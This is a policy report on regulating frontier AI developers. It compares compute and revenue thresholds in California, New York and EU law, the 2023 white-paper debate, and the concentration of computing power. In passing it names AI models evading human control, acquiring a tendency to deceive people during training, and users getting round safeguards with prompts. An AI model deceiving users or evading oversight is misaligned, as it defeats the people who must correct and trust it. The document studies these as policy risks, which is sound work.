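# Frontier AI developers as a regulatory chokepoint, and how long it can last

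## What does it mean to regulate AI through a few developers?

Frontier AI regulation places safety duties on the few companies building the most capable AI models. The frontier is the highest capability any AI model has reached at a given time, and the "public frontier" is the highest reached by a released model. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the frontier. These rules form a developer-focused regime, which puts duties on those who train general-purpose models and leaves those who use them to other laws. Typical duties are to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect it from theft and report accidents to a regulator.

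Such a regime treats the developers as a chokepoint, a small set of actors through which an activity must pass, so that rules on them reach the whole activity. A customs post on the only road over a mountain is a chokepoint until someone builds a second road. Whether people can build or use AI without going through these few developers depends on how models are made and what happens to them afterwards.

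### From training to release

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, such as holding a conversation, writing software or summarising a scientific paper. It consists of an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers don't write these numbers by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the steps developers use to produce them.

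Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. They then pretrain a language model, which repeatedly predicts the next word, or part of a word, in text while an algorithm adjusts its weights to make better predictions more likely. Pretraining covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards the outputs it wants more of. The reward may come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as honest and harmless assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the leading American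 developers.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The figure 10^26 FLOP recurs in American proposals. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and 20,000 such chips would need about two months. Compute is therefore a fair proxy for the money and hardware a developer has, but a worse one for what the finished model can do, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, rises as methods and data improve.

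Once a model's weights (its trained parameters) are final, the developer can keep them private or publish them. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner, so the developer can watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Nobody can recall it, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and they can run it where no one is monitoring. A regulator working through the developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely mostly on rules that apply before release.

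Other companies then catch up. A fast follower is a developer that reaches a capability months after the first developer, usually at lower cost. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a capability level and the first open-weight model to match it. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put this lag at less than a year.

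### Why start with the trainers?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts almost a billion users of general-purpose AI by the start of 2026. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. Joining them is expensive. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

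Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument for regulating developers is that much of the danger arises in training. If it arose elsewhere, the small number of developers would be a poor reason to regulate them. When a model acquires a tendency to deceive people during training, every customer gets that tendency too, and hardly any customer can detect it. Governments also have few officials who understand the technology, and spreading them across the whole economy would leave the riskiest work with the least supervision.

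Rules on use can also cost more. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and corporate users write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to jobs, credit, insurance and similar services. On their reading, an employer might have had to write both documents just to advertise a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This argument is weaker than the one about training, because the bill was very broad and aimed at discrimination, so it is little evidence of how a narrow rule on, say, AI in chemical laboratories would fare.

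### The 2023 white paper

In July 2023, 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a detailed case for this approach in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control.

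They base their case on three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, because specific skills sometimes improve abruptly as models grow and nobody can test for every possible task. Safeguards on a released model are unreliable, since users keep finding prompts that get round them. The third problem is that models spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and vastly less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. Thieves could steal the weights, developers could publish them, and rivals commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced result within one to two years.

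Anderljung and colleagues conclude from this that supervising hospitals, banks and other identifiable users would come too late. By then, a criminal or a hostile government who will ignore rules on use might have the same model. So they want regulators to intervene during development, at release and afterwards. Expert bodies would write safety standards, developers would have to disclose what they are building, and a supervisory authority would enforce the standards. Only the highest-risk work would need a licence. The first standards would require risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, release conditions that match the assessed risk, and new assessments as people discover more of a model's abilities.

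Proliferation is the reason to regulate developers early, but if it happens fast enough, it will also make regulating them fail.

The group did not settle which developers to cover. Some members preferred to define the frontier by novelty, for instance as any model trained with more compute than those already in use. This is a frontier-relative threshold, which moves with the most advanced models so that it always covers the leaders. The white paper's main definition is closer to a fixed-hazard threshold, which covers every developer whose models reach a set level of danger, however many there are. An appendix offers 10^26 FLOP as a simple test that developers can apply before training, but notes that rising algorithmic efficiency would let more and more dangerous models fall below it.

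### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, replied within the month with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), an essay that began as a "red team" review looking for ways the white paper could go wrong. He argues that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no one can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A developer who must prove a model safe can therefore only withhold it and sell access through a narrow service. People inside the company keep the full version, and can modify it, study its weights and use it to build the next one faster. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of regulation fear, those few companies could end up stronger than any state, and a licensing system would keep challengers out.

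Howard would regulate high-risk applications instead, make operators disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and keep strong models open so that defenders have them too.

The essay's second argument, that control is futile, fits awkwardly with its first. Howard reasons that weights are easy to copy, and that most governments and every company on the Fortune Global 2000 list could afford about $100 million, a plausible price for GPT-4. If everyone can get the models, it is hard to see how a few companies could monopolise them. Howard answers that rich firms, governments and criminals will obtain the full models by training or theft, while the law-abiding majority makes do with the narrow service. For that to happen, models must spread widely enough to arm attackers but not widely enough to help defenders. Whether they will is a factual question that depends largely on how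 many followers publish their weights.

Anderljung and colleagues had themselves listed centralised power and industry capture of the regulator among the dangers of their plan. As remedies, they proposed powers to intervene against abuses of market dominance and public support for access to low-risk systems. Howard wanted outsiders to have the full versions of frontier models, which neither remedy would give them.

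The dispute has continued since both documents appeared. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, makes the current case for focusing on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already responded to an earlier essay in the series by asking why anyone would let the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company then winning the race. Karpf's complaint is about who writes the rules, so a government could address it by writing them itself and still aiming them at developers, but this would not address Howard's complaint.

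### One assumption, three claims

Supporters of developer-focused rules have openly acknowledged that the rules depend on AI development being concentrated in a few companies. Anderljung and colleagues write that their scheme "partly relies on an assumption" that highly capable models will continue to require large resources. They add that if millions of actors could build such models, more of the effort should go into regulating use and protecting against dangerous uses.

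A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Regulators of nuclear power and offshore installations already require them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) lists the conditions under which requiring a safety case works better than writing specific rules. One is that the requirement covers few developers, so that few companies bear the extra cost, enforcement is cheaper and officials can review each case promptly and thoroughly. Buhl and colleagues think frontier AI meets this condition because only a handful of companies can afford to develop it, but they say it is unclear whether that will last.

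"Concentration" runs together three claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

- **Origin:** dangerous capabilities appear first in a few companies.
- **Reach:** the law can identify those companies and bind them.
- **Delay:** the capabilities do not become available elsewhere before defences exist.

A dangerous ability that surfaced first in a model from outside the leading group, such as one built by a university or start-up, would be evidence against the origin claim. A cheap copy that arrived later would not. The white paper cites a possible case in which researchers set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues leave such specialised systems to more targeted law, arguing that their makers can foresee the harm. That is reasonable, but it limits the origin claim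 to general-purpose models. Users can also discover new abilities, as when people found that models solved harder problems if told to reason step by step. A developer can respond to such a discovery if its model is closed, but it no longer controls a model whose weights it has released.

The reach claim fails if a dangerous model falls outside the legal test, or if its developer is somewhere the regulator has no power. Howard predicted a radical failure, in which volunteers pool their home computers and train a large model with no company to regulate. A more ordinary failure has already appeared at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A law that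 relied on that threshold alone would miss those models. Because McCandlish said only "most", the largest models may still have used more, as a commenter noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The origin claim is unaffected, since Anthropic is still a leading company. The problem is with using training compute as the test, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already described as easy to measure but only a very imperfect proxy for risk. Legislators can choose another measure, such as a company's spending.

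The delay claim is the hardest to test because it compares two lengths of time. One is the preparation window, which runs from a capability's first appearance in a covered company to its availability outside the rules. The other is the time society needs to build defences. The lag is a common way to estimate the window, but a theft can close the window sooner. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the files on public websites. The white paper includes this among five examples of proliferation, but not all five are evidence against delay. DeepMind surpassed OpenAI's GPT-3 with a model developed about seven months after GPT-3's announcement, but DeepMind is a frontier developer that the same rules would cover. Stanford researchers distilled an imitation of ChatGPT for under $600 about three months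 after the original came out, though later research found that such copies fell short of the models they imitated.

A short lag does no damage if defenders can act quickly, or if the model adds little to what an attacker could already do. Whether a lag is long enough therefore depends on the hazard. Nine months might be enough for software companies to patch the flaws a new model can find, but far too little for every firm that synthesises DNA to start screening its orders.

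## Which companies do the rules cover, and do the tests for coverage still work?

Legislators who want to regulate frontier developers must define them in terms that a company can check and a court can apply. California, New York and the European Union all start with a model's training compute, but they set different thresholds and attach different conditions. The US federal government has so far relied on companies to volunteer.

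### California and New York

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. No research had found that models become dangerous at that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the number as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4 and Claude 3. Critics objected that falling costs would eventually bring ordinary models over the threshold, so legislators added a condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

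A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the training-cost test with a revenue test. As the National Law Review explains, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The legal definition of a frontier developer is narrower than the ordinary meaning, since a company can reach the frontier of capability without crossing 10^26 operations.

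Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the office assessments of the risks from using their models internally. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing therefore has only the duties that apply to every frontier developer, however capable its model is. A company with $50 billion in revenue has none of these duties if it has no model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

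California's legislators expected these definitions to become outdated, so they required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only advise, because legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the department's criteria, which include whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it and whether anyone outside the company can verify the answer. Compute satisfies the first criterion but is hard for outsiders to verify, since developers usually keep their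 figures secret.

California officials may soon propose much broader rules. A state report of November 2026 recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and release, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are recommendations, and SB 53 remains the law.

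New York's RAISE Act now follows California's law closely. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 used a threshold of $100 million in compute costs and also covered some distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, combines the 10^26 compute threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Illinois has become the third state with a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states' rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

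### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold and has no revenue test. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which under Article 51 means models with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the underlying test is relative to the frontier. No one can make that comparison from financial or computing records, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

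A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the test, or once it knows that the model will. It can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

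Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, even if it is small, based outside the EU or publishes the weights. The duties began in August 2025, and the Act as adopted gave the Commission the power to fine developers from August 2026.

### Washington

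The federal government has no equivalent statute. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

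With a list of signatories, unlike a formula, nobody has to argue about whether a company is covered. But companies join by choice, so the accord doesn't bind an American start-up that declines to sign or any Chinese developer.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. His November essay outlines rules that would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The essay sets out principles, but Anthropic had already drafted a bill, which the news site Politico obtained in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked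 only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk.

The draft's compute threshold has drawn more criticism than its hazard test. It treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the resulting argument that such a rule would raise costs for smaller developers and give the richest laboratories an advantage.

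In November, Representative Lori Trahan released a rival proposal in Congress, an updated FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor for AI law (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The proposal also adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that build their own successors.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Sacks put the leading models at 10^27. Four days later, McCandlish undercut that figure by saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26, and many considerably less. McCandlish said in a later post, reported by backslashN, that this count includes post-training, so the gap does not come from leaving out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

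Vladimir Nesov, the commenter who noted that the largest models may still have used more, means Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. Nesov would put Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below the threshold. These are guesses. Nesov previously estimated that the Opus 4 models began with 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training, but now thinks the true figure may be about a quarter of that. An official relying on the earlier estimate would have concluded that SB 53 covered those models, although by Anthropic's account it probably did not.

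Kaplan explains that models below 10^26 could advance the frontier because algorithmic progress has done more than compute to raise capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Kaplan also thinks a developer might one day stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. Compute would remain perhaps the most important resource for such a company, but it would use most of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and much of that is not counted in any one model's total.

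Anthropic had supported the compute threshold of 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has asked legislators to lower it to 10^25 for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish's example of what the higher threshold misses is an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which fell outside the rules because they relied on compute alone. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Anthropic cannot see its rivals' numbers to confirm this.

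Sacks's comparison looks much weaker after the disclosure, but the worry about start-ups does not depend on it. A chip capable of 10^15 operations per second might achieve 40 per cent of that during training. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million. Many start-ups can raise $14 million. How many of them Anthropic's proposal would cover depends on how the final bill defines a "large" developer. That definition concerns companies, so changing the compute threshold cannot settle it.

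### Models against the two lines

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, publishes compute estimates for many models whose developers have released enough detail. The usual method is to multiply the number of parameters active for each token (a piece of text) by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token, with two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it.

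Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, shows how this works. It has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. Moonshot trained it on roughly 30.5 trillion tokens, including those used to train the earlier model it was built on. Six times 32 billion times 30.5 trillion is 5.9 × 10^24, close to Epoch AI's published 5.8 × 10^24.

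| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU presumption) | Above 10^26 (California, New York) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | No | No | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Meta, its developer |
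| Most Claude models of 2026 | Closed | Below 10^26, many well below | Probably, for many | No | McCandlish, in IT之家 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Closed | About 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Nesov's working guess, in backslashN |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Closed | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Epoch AI |

These figures vary in reliability. Meta reported its own total, Epoch AI calculated the totals for the Chinese models from published details, and the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 rest on indirect evidence. Nesov offered the figure for Fable 5 only as a working assumption.

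Even allowing for large errors in the compute estimates, the EU's presumption covers GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and leaves out Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model that anyone can download. Moonshot used a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute. The threshold was meant to separate the most capable models from the rest, but it now misses some newer models that are more capable than older ones it covers, because they took less compute to train.

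The Chinese models are also much closer to the 10^25 threshold than to the American threshold of 10^26. A successor to Kimi K2.5 would need only 1.7 times as much compute to cross 10^25, which a modest increase in size and data would supply, so later models in the same family may well have crossed it. Reaching 10^26 would take 17 times as much. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would therefore cover many Claude models immediately and might soon cover the larger open-weight models, though not DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.5 themselves.

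### A covered company can release an uncovered model

SB 53 may still cover Anthropic despite the company's disclosure. The Act defines a frontier developer as someone who *has trained* a model using more than 10^26 operations, so one such model is enough. If Nesov is right about Fable, Anthropic qualifies, and its revenue makes it a large developer.

Many of the duties still attach to particular models. A company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Its framework has to cover its frontier models, and it only has to report incidents that involve them. If Anthropic trained one model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a second, equally dangerous, with 8 × 10^25, it would have to publish a transparency report only for the first. An accident with the second might never be reported to the Office of Emergency Services. Under the EU Act, both models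 would exceed the threshold and each would carry its own duties.

The distinction matters more for newcomers than for established firms. Most companies that grew when capability required enormous training runs have crossed 10^26 operations at least once. A newcomer using the methods of 2026 or 2027 might catch up with them without doing so, as Kaplan envisages, and California's rules would not apply to it even if its revenue passed $500 million. Some of its older competitors would still have to file reports on models no stronger than its own.

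### When pretraining stops growing

Governments first adopted compute thresholds when developers made better models chiefly by pretraining bigger ones on more data. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the standard view at the time was that pretraining consumed about 99 per cent of the training budget. Anything that slows the growth of pretraining, such as cost, a shortage of data or a deliberate limit, gives developers a reason to improve models in other ways, most of which show up less clearly in a count of training compute.

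In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It beat other frontier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many of those models too, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both fields.

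A model's benchmark scores can rise substantially with little change in pretraining. 机器之心 gives scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149, although their pretrained base models were almost equally good at predicting text. GPT-4.5 scored only 137, despite having a clearly better base model. Kaplan uses this comparison to argue against relying on pretraining limits alone, because laboratories would respond by applying heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models.

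In principle, a count of all training compute can keep up with that shift, since both SB 53 and the EU Act include reinforcement learning. But the count leaves out computation that happens after training. A reasoning model usually gives better answers when it has longer to think, so weights that are harmless when run with little compute can be dangerous with more. Users can also divide a task among dozens of small models running in parallel. Each may have taken little compute to train, and a training threshold doesn't measure what they can do together.

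Training compute is also getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples. A developer may use a large model to write millions of practice problems for a small one, and someone has to decide whether that compute counts toward the small model's total. The EU Act's preamble includes generating synthetic data, while California's definition mentions only training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy. Future models may keep learning after release, so their training would never end. And a covered model may discover a better design for its successor, which then needs too little compute to be covered.

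These questions can all be answered, but each jurisdiction can answer them differently, and a company near the threshold has a strong incentive to choose the answer that keeps its model below it. To check, regulators would have to audit training records in detail, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would make anyone safer.

Defining coverage directly by dangerous capability, which seems to avoid this problem, is difficult because evaluators can't yet measure many of these capabilities reliably, least of all during training, when they emerge. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that it gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. A compute threshold doesn't create this incentive. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to base coverage on something other than the model.

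### Regulating the company

Under their proposal, a law would cover companies based on how much they spend developing general-purpose AI. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on such research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks with reasoning comparable to or better than a typical human's. A bank that spends more than $1 billion on fraud detection would therefore not be covered. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and legislators could count only spending on compute or combine the spending test with others.

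Anthropic shows how a trigger based on research spending differs from a compute threshold. The company spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that went to serving customers, but if a fifth went to research, Anthropic would have passed the trigger in those three months, however much compute went into any one Claude model.

American law already regulates some industries at the level of the company. Much of financial regulation applies to the bank as a whole, because banks' services change constantly and a management failure can make a sound bank dangerous overnight. Drug regulators approve one product at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and stays the same once it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks. Developers update their models continually, and no one has a good definition of when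 an updated model becomes a new one. Instead of reporting on each new model, a covered company could report at regular intervals on any major capabilities it had found in any of its systems, and again before a decision likely to increase those capabilities substantially.

Such a law could also address dangers that don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build a model. Two models may also be more dangerous together than separately, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent without knowledge of biological weapons and the other has that knowledge but little skill as an agent. Someone has to examine the whole company to notice that combination.

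The company test also has practical advantages. Budgets change more slowly than training methods, and legislators can understand them without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. A high enough threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance and lets officials concentrate on five or ten firms. A large developer might try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long treated connected companies as one, and the attempt would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier.

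SB 53 already regulates partly at the level of the company. It has a revenue test, and some of its duties, such as protecting employees who report dangers, concern the company's conduct. But the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations, so the weakness of the compute threshold affects the whole Act. Covering companies that met either a spending test or a compute test would close that gap for rich companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such combinations but don't settle on one.

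### The follower that spends little

Spending shows fairly well which companies lead, but it is a poor measure of which ones can do harm. Suppose a company with an annual research budget of $200 million tries to reproduce last year's best model using published methods and some distillation, then publishes the weights of the result. Its final training run takes 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as Kimi K2.5. On the assumptions used above, that run costs about $8 million. The rest of the budget pays for staff, data and the experiments that make the run work.

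This company would fall below all of these thresholds. Its spending is a fifth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger. The compute threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act is 17 times the company's compute, and the threshold for the EU presumption is less than twice its compute. Cutting the spending trigger to $100 million would bring the company in, along with many of the smaller companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan set out to spare. If the company were Chinese, an American state would also face the problem of enforcing its rules abroad.

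Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the objection themselves and reply that the leading firms will still need special supervision even if dangerous models spread, because some dangers will appear at those firms first and in their most severe form. This is a sound reason to regulate the leaders, and it supports the claim that dangerous capabilities originate with them. It does not support the claim about delay, because a follower outside the rules can release a dangerous capability that the leaders developed a year earlier, while regulators are focused on newer ones.

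They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for models behind the frontier. A second set of company rules might work if the number of followers able to build the dangerous systems stayed manageable, but they doubt it would for long. Restricting who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without close cooperation between governments. They do confidently recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

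California's proposed baseline for every AI company would cover domestic companies that trail the frontier developers, regardless of their size. Officials would then have to supervise far more firms and spread their scarce expertise more thinly, which is what Ball and Ramakrishnan most want to avoid. A light duty, such as testing for a few severe hazards before publishing weights, would be easier to supervise than the full set of rules.

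Under the laws now in force, only the EU's power of designation could cover the hypothetical company as it stands. The Commission could cite the benchmark results and number of users of the company's model, whatever the training had cost. But this evidence mostly becomes available after release, and by the time a designation bound the developer, other people would already have copied the model.

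## Why do so few companies build the most capable models?

At the rental prices assumed above, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Most governments and many companies could pay that, yet only about half a dozen developers have a model near the top of the rankings. The $140 million doesn't cover the long programme of research that comes before the run, which a company needs in order to know what to run.

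### What the price of a training run leaves out

Before training the model it will sell, a developer trains many smaller ones to learn which ideas work and whether they still work at a larger scale. It also generates synthetic data, rehearses the final run and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three companies spent on this work. They took total spending on research computing from Hong Kong listing documents for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, and from press reports for OpenAI. They then used market rental prices for chips to estimate the cost of the final runs for the models each company released.

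| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on other research computing as on final training runs, not counting researchers' pay. The ratio is probably smaller when measured in operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

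The cost of the final training run can fall while the total cost of development rises. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, yet a regulator who tracked only final training runs would have concluded that the company was cutting back.

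Followers can skip some of the experiments. They read the leaders' papers, hear rumours, study how a released model behaves, or just learn that something is possible and stop wasting effort on alternatives. If these savings are large, followers should devote a larger share of their research computing to final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but much of the difference comes from its video models, and without them its share falls to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu rightly doubt that three companies can settle the question. The figures do show that the low cost of a final run, such as the one DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, is a poor guide to what it would cost to start from nothing.

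### Who has the computing power?

A frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips all year, for experiments and for serving customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster, about fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Across the industry, capital spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Companies that already sell a leading model can raise such sums much more easily. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, which helps it secure the next year's chips.

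The usual unit for comparing computing power is the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five best-resourced developers were using at the end of 2025, on both owned and rented chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
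| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These quantities are huge, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. If chips take three months to start running after delivery, about 16 million were running, and the five medians add up to 38 per cent of that. If they take six months, only 12 million were running, and the share is about half. The shorter delay looks more realistic, since CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its installations took about three months, and later that year that they took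 weeks.

Google and Meta hold much of the remainder. Together they own about a third of the world total, but Epoch AI's first guess is that their frontier laboratories use only around half of that. Google rents a lot to cloud customers, and both companies need chips to choose which videos, posts and ads people see. Other likely users are smaller developers of language models, firms that run open-weight models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics.

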